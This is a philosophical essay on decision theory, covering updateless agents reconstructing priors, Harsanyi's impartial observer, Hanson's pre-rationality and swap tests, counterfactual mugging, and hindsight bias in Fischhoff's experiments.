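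A late adopter can mostly leave this dispute to utilitarians, because it wants utilities that guide choices under uncertainty, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are defined to do that. It has more reason to worry about how to compare different people's utility scales. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which gambles they prefer. If we multiply the weak one's utilities by a, then at equal odds keeping everything is still worth 5, but sharing is worth 3.54(1 + a), so sharing is better only if a is above 0.41. Greaves accepts that, for this reason, Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted sum.

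Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If I had your biology and life history, I would have your utility function, so comparing your utility with mine means comparing two conditions I could be in. This explains what *a* means, but the strong neighbour still has to estimate its value for a life that neighbour has never led.

### Values that refer to oneself

Even if the agent can settle the odds and the scales, it may have no reason to go behind the veil if its values are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them, as in "I want to be well fed". Dai lists these values first among the open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Updateless decision theory assumes that agents don't have them, because its utility function ranks whole worlds and doesn't change when the agent learns who it is. People seem to have them,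 and Dai doesn't know what to do about that.

An agent that cares equally about both neighbours can choose to share without using the veil. It can add up their utilities, which total 10 + 0 = 10 for keeping everything and 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14 for sharing. This requires a common scale for the two people's utilities, but not a probability of being either person.

Suppose the strong neighbour is Ann, who cares only about Ann. According to a commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, this sort of selfishness fits a fixed utility function, so it needn't be indexical. But Ann learns nothing about what is good for Ann by imagining that she is the person next door. Sharing can help her only through histories in which Ann herself is weak, so she needs a prior over histories.

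That leaves an agent that cares about itself, whoever it turns out to be. Behind the veil, it would choose to share, and it would want to commit to sharing before it learned its position. Once it learns that it is strong, the same values favour keeping everything, since 10 is more than 7.07. A late adopter already knows its position, and its present values give it no reason to act as if it didn't.

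A reply to Dai in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* treats this as a failure of rationality. The commenter argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that copies that disagree should be able to negotiate until they agree. This is convincing for copies with a shared past, because the original could have expected to become any of them. But two neighbours have no common earlier self who could have become either one, so there is nobody for whom the commitment would have been sensible. Researchers have compared what people choose with and without knowing their position, but a change in people's choices wouldn't show that a selfish agent has reason to make the same change.

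### Insurance or impartiality

Sharing behind the veil can look like buying insurance, which is prudent even if the house never burns down, because it might have. The motive for insuring is entirely selfish, and it depends on the risk having been real and on an insurer who would have paid out. Moral impartiality depends on neither. An impartial person gives the weak neighbour's interests equal weight even if they could never have been weak themselves.

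Insurance and impartiality can require different values of k. If the child of a strong family always had a 90% chance of ending up strong, sharing would not be worthwhile as insurance, because keeping everything would be worth 9 and sharing at most 7.07. But an impartial observer who counts one strong person and one weak person would set k at 1/2 and share.

Harsanyi treated the luck of birth and later luck alike because he thought life begins with a lottery. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, report his view that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. If so, starting out poor and becoming poor later are the same kind of bad luck, and it makes sense to handle them the same way. A late adopter could then use one method for both Omega's coin and its own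 strength.

Grant and colleagues show that this equivalence is an extra assumption. They distinguish accidents of birth, which determine who the observer is, from life chances, the risks that people actually face. Suppose two people want something that only one of them can have. We could give it to one of them or toss a coin. Harsanyi's observer has a 50% chance of getting it either way, so is indifferent. Someone who cares about fairness may prefer the coin, because it gives both people a real chance. Harsanyi's observer also doesn't care who faces a given risk, even if one person is much more comfortable with risk than the other.

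Without the assumption, an observer who accepts each person's preferences and is consistent about each kind of lottery separately ranks policies by

V = the sum over i of zi × φi(Ui),

where zi is the chance of being person i, Ui is that person's expected utility, and φi is some increasing function. Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which every φi is a straight line, which is true exactly when the observer is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances. Suppose that having the good is worth 1, not having it is worth 0, and φi is the square root for both people. Giving it to one of them then has a value of 0.5. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and the square root of that is 0.71, so this observer prefers the coin.

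Omega's coin toss is a chance event within an agent's life, whereas being one neighbour rather than the other is an accident of birth. An agent can therefore agree to pay Omega without committing itself to share with its neighbour. A selfish argument based on a lottery before life is also weak, because nobody existed then to run the risk. In Harsanyi's model, the wealthy capitalist has moral preferences as well as personal ones, and the model doesn't determine which to act on. Harsanyi doesn't claim that the capitalist has a selfish reason to adopt the moral standpoint.

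## Pre-priors: asking where one's prior came from

An agent that sets its position aside still has to judge how likely that position was, and the position may have shaped that judgment. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson proposed criticising a prior by asking how the agent came to have it. He wanted to show that rational agents should share the same prior, and didn't discuss updateless agents, but a late adopter can apply the same criticism to a prior it has reconstructed.

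Some origins clearly discredit a belief. In one of Hanson's examples, someone is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter adjusted their brain to give them odd beliefs. It seems irrational to keep believing this. In the later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines that someone randomly changed your prior with a brain probe a few minutes ago, and suggests you would probably want to reverse the change. It's less obvious what to do about genes and upbringing, which may also influence people's priors.

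### The pre-rationality condition

Standard models of belief can't represent these worries, because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge. An agent in such a model can't be unsure which prior it has, or ask how likely it was to get a different one. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which the agent doesn't yet know which prior it will get. He calls the agent at this stage a pre-agent and its beliefs the pre-prior.

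An ordinary prior gives a probability to each state of the world. A pre-prior gives a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a list of who gets which prior. If qi is agent i's pre-prior and p1 to pN are the agents' priors, the pre-rationality condition is

qi(E given p1, p2, ..., pN) = pi(E) for every event E.

The agent's prior must be what the pre-agent would believe after learning which prior each agent got. Different agents can have different pre-priors.

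A pre-agent from before birth couldn't know about genetics, which people learn about during their lives. Hanson supplies such knowledge by conditioning both sides on background information B, which can include what the agent now knows about how people come to have their priors. A late adopter can therefore put its present knowledge of psychology in B, as long as it keeps its own position out.

### What the condition implies

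The right side of the equation mentions only the agent's own prior, so the left side can't depend on anyone else's. If the agent's own prior is P, then

qi(E given pi = P) = P(E),

and learning the other agents' priors changes nothing. Suppose the agent could have received a prior that gives E a probability of 0.6 or one that gives it 0.4. Its pre-prior must then make E 60% likely in the first case and 40% likely in the second. The agent has to believe that its prior tracks the truth, and that other people's priors track it only to the extent that they vary with its own.

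Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely. They can't believe this if they think they got their priors through ordinary genetic inheritance. If there were a gene for optimism, whether someone inherited it would not depend on whether optimism was warranted, and a sister's gene would be no less reliable a guide to the truth than one's own.

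A second consequence concerns swapped priors. Suppose agent 1 has prior P and agent 2 has prior P′, and agent 1's pre-prior makes E equally likely if they had got each other's:

q1(E given p1 = P, p2 = P′) = q1(E given p1 = P′, p2 = P).

By the pre-rationality condition, the left side equals P(E) and the right side equals P′(E), so the two priors must agree on E. By Bayes' rule, the same follows if the swap was as likely as the actual assignment both when E is true and when E is false. Siblings who get their genes at random are in this situation for most events, so they can't keep disagreeing while attributing the disagreement to their genes.

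In *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, Levinstein (2015) reaches the same asymmetry without pre-priors. Alice and Bob are equally rational and have the same evidence. If Alice updates by conditioning and plans to ignore Bob's opinion whatever it is, she has to treat it as a noisy copy of her own, which Levinstein finds hard to justify. In Levinstein's example, Alice gives each of 500 independent claims a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives each 0.4. Alice is then about 99.9996% sure that more than half of the claims are true, while Bob gives this a probability of about 0.0002%. They would make large bets against each other while admitting that the opposite view was just as rational.

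### The two-coin example

In 2009, Wei Dai worked through a simple case in which a programmer builds an AI with a prior about a single toss of coin A. The optimistic prior, O, gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the pessimistic prior, P, gives it 0.4. The programmer chooses between them by tossing coin B, which is independent of coin A. The AI starts with prior O and then learns how the programmer chose it.

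To be pre-rational, the AI needs a pre-prior q for which

q(A lands heads given O) = 0.6 and q(A lands heads given P) = 0.4.

But the AI's prior depends only on coin B. Since B is independent of A, both of these probabilities must equal q(A lands heads), which can't be both 0.6 and 0.4. So no pre-prior satisfies the condition. A pre-prior that gives heads on A probability 0.6 fails the second equation, and one that gives it 0.5 fails both.

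The AI could satisfy the condition if the coins were correlated like this:

| | A lands heads | A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets O | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AI gets P | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Learning that it got O would then raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The coins would have to be correlated in this way for the AI's prior to track the truth, but the programmer insists that they are independent.

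The table also has the pre-agent starting at 0.5, which is the average of the two beliefs it might end up with. As Huttegger notes, the principle that a prior should be an average of one's possible later beliefs fails when beliefs can shift without evidence. Coin B causes such a shift, because it gives the AI a belief about coin A without giving it any information about coin A.

The AI still obeys the laws of probability. It thinks heads is 60% likely, and that heads would have been just as likely if coin B had led the programmer to make it a pessimist. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), Demski agrees that the AI breaks no law but thinks something is wrong with it anyway, even if the AI has no way to fix it.

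Repeated tosses would correct the AI's view of a coin. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a case that is harder to correct, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's optimism by mashing the number keys. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't know. For a late adopter, those unknowns include how likely it was to end up in another position and how others would have treated it there.

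### The swap test

Hanson doesn't discuss reconstructed priors, but his result about swapped priors suggests testing them by asking whether the agent would have arrived at the same prior in the other position. This is one of several safeguards against favouring one's own position.

The agent that treated tails as evidence about its initial credences fails the test. Its average prior weight on heads fell to about 0.009, but the same reasoning would have given heads a weight of about 0.47 if the coin had landed heads. An agent that uses the known fairness of the coin passes because it gets 1/2 either way.

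Let k again be the strong neighbour's prior probability of being strong. Suppose it would reconstruct k as 0.5 if it were strong and 0.4 if it were weak. A pre-agent that learned it would reconstruct 0.5 could infer that it would be strong. But pre-rationality requires it to be only 50% sure, so the reconstruction fails. If k differs between the two positions, the only values that satisfy pre-rationality are 1 when the agent is strong and 0 when it is weak. Those are its present beliefs, so it hasn't reconstructed anything. If k is the same in both positions, the pre-agent learns nothing about its position from k, and any value of k can satisfy the condition.

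The swap test is stricter than Hanson's condition when the link between position and prior is looser. Suppose the neighbour reconstructs k as 0.6 or 0.4, and gets 0.6 more often when the neighbour is strong, with the same probabilities as the correlated coins. This satisfies Hanson's condition, because the prior is correlated with the truth. But a late adopter is trying to leave out the truth about its position, so a prior correlated with that truth is unsuitable.

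Passing the test doesn't show that k is right. The neighbour can still get a k of 1/2 or 1/50, depending on whether it counts the two neighbours or the whole district. It passes with either figure if it would have reasoned the same way when weak, but it keeps everything if k is 1/2 and shares if k is 1/50. The test also has to cover r, the chance that the other neighbour would have shared. A neighbour fails if it doubts other people's generosity only when it has something to give, even if its k never changes.

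The agent must also decide what counts as being in the other position. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) raises this problem for arguments that rational agents must share a prior. One person might think they could have been any human, while another might think they could only have been a human who can follow Bayesian reasoning, and they will generally have different priors. Requiring them to agree about whom to include would presuppose the shared standpoint the argument was meant to establish. Likewise, the strong neighbour will probably pass if it imagines itself in the weak house with its present education and habits of thought. If it imagines having grown up there, it may well find it would have chosen a different k, but it could reply that this other self would have been mistaken.

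### Riana's and Sally's AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, used that reply against pre-rationality. In his example, people can win kits for building an AI in a lottery with three-digit tickets. Rational Riana wins one and builds an AI that assigns every ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the lottery had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit. She thinks tickets are more likely to win when she holds them, and her AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

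Riana's AI knows all this but isn't pre-rational. The condition requires Sally's next ticket to have a 1 in 10 chance in the case where Sally got the kit, but the earlier lottery has no effect on the next one. Yudkowsky thinks Riana's AI is quite rational to dismiss the other AI as irrational. If it averaged the two AIs' estimates instead, it would give Sally's ticket a chance of about 5%, which is fifty times too high.

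Hanson accepted that his definition of pre-rationality excludes someone who reasonably believes they would have had crazy beliefs if a crazy person had programmed them. His main concern was people who agree that none of them is crazy but claim they can still reasonably have different priors. This narrows the condition's purpose, and it means that failing it doesn't always show that an agent's present prior is wrong.

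In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) defends something like Yudkowsky's position. In one case, parents tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. The other twin got a treatment with the opposite effect. Jill, who got the first treatment, believes in God. According to Elga, learning about the toss should reduce her confidence only if it suggests that she has violated her own standards of reasoning. If the treatment changed the standards themselves, and she applies them correctly, she may be entitled to think she got lucky. Otherwise, no reasonable person could learn that a coin toss had determined how they form judgments. Elga considers this absurd, since Jill's parents could show her a video of the toss.

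Levinstein is less permissive when both priors are rational. If Alice finds out that someone programmed her with a randomly selected rational prior, she has no reason to prefer it to the others. This is compatible with what Yudkowsky says about Riana's AI, which can defend its figure by counting the possible tickets, without mentioning who built it.

A late adopter that fails the swap test can't easily use Elga's defence. Elga compares someone who may have violated their own standards to a pilot at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair judgment without the pilot noticing. The pilot should doubt a difficult fuel calculation even if it happens to be correct. An agent that tries to keep its position out of its prior has made that a standard for itself. If it finds that k would have been different in the other position, it has evidence that it broke the standard in at least one of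 the two positions. It can still dismiss its other self's answer, but only by pointing to a mistake that it would also count against itself.

### Trading with the agent one might have been

Dai's response to Yudkowsky drew on Nesov's idea that agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Each changes its behaviour because it expects the other to make a matching change. Dai applies this idea to the two coins in *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* (2009). The optimistic and pessimistic AIs are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too, and no other value has this symmetry.

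A scoring rule shows why both might agree. Suppose each AI announces a probability of heads, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. These are the penalties the optimistic AI expects, using its own belief that heads is 60% likely:

| Announcements by the optimist and the pessimist | Penalty if B makes it an optimist | Penalty if B makes it a pessimist | Average |
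|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Although the optimist still thinks 0.6 is correct, it expects the deal to reduce the average penalty. The pessimist's calculation is the same with heads and tails reversed.

But the AI already knows that it is the optimist. The deal adds 0.01 to its expected penalty in its own world and saves 0.03 only in a world that didn't happen. So it has the same reason to refuse as an agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails. It will accept only if it is already updateless about coin B, cares about the other world and gives its own world a prior weight below 3/4. The weight is 1/2 here because B is a fair coin. In the neighbours' case the corresponding weight is k, so the neighbour can't use this kind of trade to find k.

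The trade is also harder to arrange without symmetry. By the same scoring rule, Riana's AI would expect to gain if both AIs gave Sally's ticket a chance of about 5%, because Sally's AI would gain more in accuracy than Riana's would lose. But another natural compromise is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a chance of about 1%. Riana's AI has no obvious reason to expect Sally's to choose the same compromise, or to consider a deal at all.

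Dai adds that an updateless agent in such a trade would choose a policy that coordinates with its counterparts, without literally changing its prior. Dai isn't sure whether that is enough or whether the agent needs to become pre-rational.

### Which belief should change?

An agent that fails pre-rationality can change either its prior or its beliefs about where that prior came from. The second option is clearly wrong if it means pretending that two independent coins are correlated. Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should keep it and change its prior to match. Dai objected that this may leave the prior unchanged. If the optimistic AI bases its pre-prior on its present beliefs, it will assign heads a probability of 0.6 whichever way coin B landed, and its corrected prior will still be 0.6. A pessimistic AI would likewise stay at 0.4. Riana's AI would rightly stay at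 1 in 1,000, but Sally's would stay at 1 in 10.

So the repair requires a pre-prior that doesn't come from the prior under examination. Demski points out that an agent normally knows its own prior for certain, so its beliefs conditional on having a different one are undefined. Conditioning on E likewise leaves an agent's beliefs given not-E undefined. Hanson defines the beliefs about other priors by adding a pre-prior from outside, but Demski asks why a constraint on a pre-prior should matter to an agent that doesn't have one. A more practical problem is that a late adopter would have to reconstruct the pre-prior too.

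In Demski's example of a repair that seems to work, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored beliefs, and the robot is designed to restore them when it sees evidence of a hit. The robot needs a rule for recognising damage and enough undamaged beliefs to repair the rest. A person whose position has influenced their beliefs for decades may have neither.

Another possible repair is to average the priors, which Demski finds reasonable for people who discover that they disagree only because of genetic chance. A commenter on Demski's post doubts that averaging arbitrary priors helps, and imagines that everyone's prior for a claim is set at birth by rolling a die and dividing by ten, so that the average is 0.35. Someone points out in reply that switching to the average reduces the expected squared error by removing the luck of the roll, but leaves any bias that everyone shares. If a whole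 district overestimates how common strong households are, averaging its residents' priors won't correct that.

The repair may need to cover values as well as beliefs. Dai argues that if agents should treat their priors as something they learned about themselves, they should apparently treat their values the same way, and would then all end up with the same values. Dai considers this a possible reductio of pre-rationality. Hanson replies that values are about the agent, whereas beliefs are about the world and so shouldn't change just because the agent does. The distinction matters for the strong neighbour because its choice depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities. It could pass the swap test with a fair k and still choose as it would with a biased k, by caring less about the histories in which it is weak.

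Hanson wasn't much troubled by the lack of a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point. He saw the condition as one more constraint on top of those already known. Demski compares it to Nash equilibrium, which describes a set of strategies that no player would change alone but doesn't explain how players reach it. Demski thinks it would be unfair to demand an account of how to reach the condition at the start, though a lasting failure to find one would count against the condition.

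A neighbour that gets a k of 0.5 from the strong position and 0.4 from the weak one can pass the swap test by using the same value in both positions. If r is 0.9, it shares when k is below about 0.47. It would therefore share if it used 0.4 or the average, 0.45, and keep everything if it used 0.5.

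## How an agent can pick the prior that suits it

A strong neighbour that wants to keep its food can choose a k of 0.5, even if 0.4 is just as reasonable and it would have argued for 0.4 if it had been weak. People can fail the swap test this way without noticing, but an agent can also do it on purpose.

### Why a free choice of prior restores ordinary updating

Suppose an agent may choose any prior that leads to its present beliefs, Q. Every such prior has the form P = kQ + (1 − k)R, where R covers the histories the agent has ruled out. Let a be the best act under Q, and suppose a beats every other act by at least g.

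Now take any policy that assigns some other act to what the agent has observed, and change only that assignment to a. Under Q, the change gains at least g. Under R it may lose something, because a predictor in another history may respond to it, but suppose it never loses more than L. As long as k doesn't depend on the policy, the change raises the policy's ex ante value by at least

kg − (1 − k)L,

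which is positive when k is greater than L/(L + g). For any such k, every policy without a is worse than one with it, so a best policy must include a.

In counterfactual mugging, refusing gains $100 on tails and loses up to $10,000 on heads, so k must be above 10,000/10,100, which is the familiar condition that w is below 1/101. An agent that sets w to 0.005 values the paying policy at −$49.50 and refuses to pay. It can still say that it is updateless and gives some weight to heads. No one can detect the trick from its present beliefs, because they are compatible with every k above zero.

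The argument needs an extra step for the transparent boxes because k does depend on the policy there. As *Coherent Care* points out, an agent that would leave the $1,000 never sees an empty first box if the predictor is accurate. But the agent can choose a prior in which the predictor may be broken. Suppose the first box is empty with probability k whatever the agent would do, and the predictor is otherwise accurate. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth (1 − k) × $1,000,000 on average and taking it is worth $1,000, so an agent that sets k above 0.999 takes it.

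An agent that can also choose R freely can justify almost anything. It can make a bad act look good by adding a being who gives a large enough reward to agents that would perform the act, as No-mega rewards those that would refuse. The instruction to follow some prior's best policy therefore rules out very little. An agent that chooses its prior to suit its present interests will act as an ordinary agent would.

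Requiring the agent to commit to one prior helps only with facts it doesn't know yet. It has no reason to skew its prior for next week's coin toss, since it can't tell which outcome it would benefit from favoring. For everything it already knows, it can still set k close to 1, which has much the same effect as freezing its present beliefs.

### Respectable priors

An obvious remedy is to allow only priors that a reasonable person could hold. This works well for a coin that everyone knows is fair, because no reasonable person would set w to 0.005.

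Paying is the better policy when the prior odds of heads are greater than the cost divided by the prize. If reasonable people put those odds anywhere between 1:2 and 2:1, an agent can choose a prior that favors either paying or refusing whenever the cost is between half the prize and twice the prize. Omega asks for a hundredth of the prize, so the agent has to pay. If Omega offered only $150 in return for the $100, the agent could refuse by choosing odds of 1:2 or pay by choosing even odds.

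The agent can therefore choose a prior that gives the result it wants whenever the range of respectable priors includes the threshold. It can escape more bargains when reasonable people disagree more widely, and evenly balanced bargains are the easiest to escape.

An agent has more freedom to pick a prior that suits it when its choice depends on two uncertain numbers. The strong neighbour shares when (1 − k)r is greater than k, where r is the chance that the other neighbour would have shared.

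| k | r | (1 − k)r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Share |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.495 | Share |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.48 | Share |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.44 | Keep everything |

Neither adjustment changes the choice on its own. Someone who checked them one at a time could accept both as harmless, and the neighbour would keep its food.

### The levers

An agent that wants a particular answer rarely has to defend a number directly, because it can choose a method that produces it. This is easy to miss in decision puzzles, which tend to assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle. Demski questions that assumption in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. A more realistic agent has existed for some time and learned a fair amount, so someone has to explain how it got the correct prior.

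The agent can choose how far back to rewind. Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that they disagree about this. Some would go back to before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Suppose the strong neighbour comes from a strong family. At nineteen it had a 90% chance of ending up strong, but before its birth, if that makes sense, the chance might have been 2%. It keeps everything if it rewinds to nineteen and shares if it rewinds to before its birth. Wyeth also notes that no agent can think through every possible commitment at birth, which is a reason to make commitments retroactively, once it has had time to see their value, but by then it also knows which ones would leave it worse off.

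The agent can also choose the universal machine that defines its simplicity prior. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some universal machines, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door make a very short program, because Bigfoot is built into the machine. Matolcsi wants a substantive answer to give the friend. A commenter replies that the question is whether Bigfoot is in the room, not what an ideal predictor would say. That is a good answer for the friend, who can open the door and look, but a late adopter that builds "tails" into its machine has no comparable way to check.

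An agent can just as easily choose which positions to count. If the strong neighbour has plenty of food but no firewood, it can count only two households when someone asks it for food, but urge the household with firewood to count all fifty in the district.

Finally, the agent can decide what counts as evidence. The compromise in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lets an agent revise its prior when it notices a possibility it had missed, so that it isn't stuck with a prior that leaves out something important. But an agent that has just seen tails could "discover" No-mega, give it a probability of 40%, and refuse to pay. It would be hard to show that the agent had thought of No-mega earlier. With the digit of pi, the agent can choose whether to treat arithmetic as evidence. If it does, it sets the digit aside and may pay. If it treats arithmetic as background knowledge that any prior should contain,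 it refuses.

### Who would reward a reconstructed prior?

After the coin lands tails, the agent can save $100 by picking a convenient prior. Whether it loses anything in the history where the coin lands heads depends on what Omega based its prediction on.

Suppose Omega predicts the agent's whole method, including how it picks its prior. If the agent would respond to tails by looking for a w below 1/101, Omega foresees this and pays nothing on heads, even if the agent calls itself updateless. DiGiovanni similarly points out that intending to follow a plan doesn't bind a person's later self, and worries that people may overestimate what such "commitments" achieve when they could still decide otherwise. An agent that can still choose its prior is also free to decide otherwise.

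Omega might instead have judged the agent years ago, when it could not foresee that the agent would become updateless. If Omega expected the earlier agent to refuse to pay, it would have paid nothing on heads, so an agent that later adopts the rule and pays on tails only loses money.

An agent that changes how it makes decisions after a prediction can still be rewarded if the prediction took the change into account. But Soares and Fallenstein found that an agent that used causal decision theory (CDT), which judges acts only by what they cause, to rewrite its decision rule still does badly when the prediction came before the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that this is true even if Omega worked out in advance what the rewritten agent would be like. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't see whether the first box contains $1 million, the rewritten agent takes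 both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that chose its policy as if the prediction hadn't been made yet would take only the first box, and would get the million if Omega had foreseen that.

The table compares two late adopters in counterfactual mugging. One honestly reconstructs w as 1/2 and pays on tails, while the other picks a convenient prior and refuses. The values are calculated from before the toss of a fair coin.

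| What Omega's prediction takes into account | Honest prior | Convenient prior |
|---|---|---|
| The whole method, including how the agent picks its prior | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Only the agent's claim to be updateless, so Omega expects both to pay | +$4,950 | +$5,000 |
| Only the agent before it adopted the rule, so Omega expects both to refuse | −$50 | $0 |

Honest reconstruction gains the agent $4,950 ex ante in the first row, but costs it $50 ex ante in each of the last two rows because Omega would treat both agents alike on heads.

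But the agent can't use the first row to choose a prior, because the $4,950 depends on w being 1/2. With w at 0.005, the same row gives −$49.50 for the honest method and $0 for the convenient one, so an agent that has already chosen the convenient prior will find that the convenient method looks best.

An agent with a reputation for honest reconstruction might earn rewards from agents it has yet to meet. If it expects such rewards, it can count them using its present beliefs, so they could justify paying Omega without a reconstructed prior. The reconstructed prior adds a reason to pay only when the rewards lie in histories the agent has ruled out.

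These conditions are hard to meet in the neighbours' case. The calculation so far is for a neighbour who, if strong, would share only with someone who would have done the same. Suppose instead that the other neighbour would share with a sharer 90% of the time and with a keeper 60% of the time. Sharing then improves the agent's chances by only 30 percentage points and is the better policy only if k is below about 0.23. If the other neighbour would have shared with everyone, or with nobody, sharing gains the agent nothing. And if the agent became updateless at forty, the other neighbour would have had to foresee both that change and how the agent would choose k.

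### Can a prior express what the agent cares about?

Choosing a prior for the result it gives looks like cheating if a prior is a belief about the world. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four interpretations of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds. They might be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds the agent is in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much the agent cares about each one.

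Dai finds all four readings arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information, such as which universal machine it uses. Saying that evolution put useful information into our genes doesn't solve this, because the prior that evolution started from would need the same defence. Dai leans towards the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but admits that this may only turn a hard problem about priors into a hard problem about values.

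This reading fits the arithmetic, because caring less about a history has the same effect on a choice as giving it a lower probability. Someone who thinks the coin is fair but cares 1/200 as much about the heads history as about the tails history will refuse Omega, as will someone who sets w to about 0.005. The first person refuses without holding a false belief.

*Coherent Care* sketches a theory that permits this kind of refusal. An agent may want good results only in the real world, so when it asks what to value, its uncertainty includes how the coin really landed. If the agent treats every fact this way, it behaves exactly like an ordinary updating agent. Demski says the sketch isn't completely worked out.

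A commenter on Dai's post objects that if there is no fact about which world is real, people might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, in which everything works out as they want. Dai replies that people presumably do care about other worlds, and that adopting such a prior would be like changing one's utility function to give everything infinite utility. He asks whether the commenter would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if persuaded that all possible worlds are real. If not, they already care more about worlds where lotteries work in the usual way.

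On this view, an agent discovers its prior rather than choosing it, but it can still misreport what it finds. Suppose an agent claims to care very little about heads. We could test this by offering it a ticket, before the next toss, that costs $1 and pays $100 on heads. If its weight on heads is w = 0.005, the ticket is worth 50 cents to it, so it should decline. If it buys the ticket, it seems to have adopted its claimed indifference to heads only after the last coin landed tails.

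The agent could answer that it cares about whichever history turns out to be real. This answer is consistent and explains why the agent would buy the ticket and still refuse Omega later. But its weights then change whenever it learns something, which is ordinary updating described in terms of care. The agent doesn't need a reconstructed prior and shouldn't claim to be using one.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi also treats priors as measures of how much one cares about different worlds. Matolcsi puts only about 0.1% of this care on a weighting by mathematical simplicity and the rest on other weightings, including one that ranks worlds by how dramatic they are. Even on this view, Matolcsi considers it "cheating" to pick a prior that puts all the care on simple worlds, because people find that prior appealing after seeing a world that appears to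 follow simple laws. Matolcsi thinks it would be more honest to start with a broader prior and then update on how simple the world looks. After that update, the other weightings have about 1% of the influence on decisions, by numbers Matolcsi admits are made up.

The complaint applies to a neighbour that has been strong for forty years and finds that it cares most about histories in which it is strong. But Matolcsi's remedy doesn't help, because if the neighbour openly updated on its strength, its k would be 1.

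A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* disputes that "care" is the right word. They are nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but not because they care more about worlds where it does. They find the norms behind induction intuitive, and those norms can differ from values without being objective. If priors depend on norms like these, an agent that picks a prior for its result can violate its own standards of reasoning even though no outside fact proves it wrong.

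If Omega can predict the agent's whole method, it pays nothing on heads to an agent that would refuse to pay on tails, whatever the reason for the refusal. An agent that really cares very little about the heads history loses little by its own standards. But if it cares equally about both histories and only says otherwise, it has given up a policy worth an expected $4,950 before the coin flip to save $100.

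## How knowing the outcome distorts judgments of what was foreseeable

A strong neighbour that wants a fair k still has to estimate it while knowing its own strength. People are bad at this kind of task. When they know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When they know more than someone else, they tend to overestimate how much the other person knows or how similarly that person would think, which economists call the curse of knowledge.

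### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some participants were not told how the war ended. Others read the same passage with a final sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, and three of the four were false.

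| Outcome | Average probability from readers told no outcome | Average probability from readers told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. In all 24, the average probability readers gave an outcome was higher when they were told it had happened. The mean increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

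Some of that increase could be real learning. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge hears that they won a fifth, it makes sense to raise the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it, so that anything they had learned from it should have made no difference. They still gave that outcome an average probability 9.2 points higher than uninformed readers had, which was not significantly smaller than the 10.8-point increase in the first experiment.

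This is much like the swap test, but with different people in each position. Everyone tries to recover the same earlier probabilities, but each group believes something different happened. One passage was about George, a therapy patient. Students who believed the fourth outcome had happened thought they would have given it about a 20% chance. Students who believed the first had happened thought they would have given the fourth about 6.5%, very close to the 6.3% from readers who didn't know the outcome.

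In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Among the students guessing, those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

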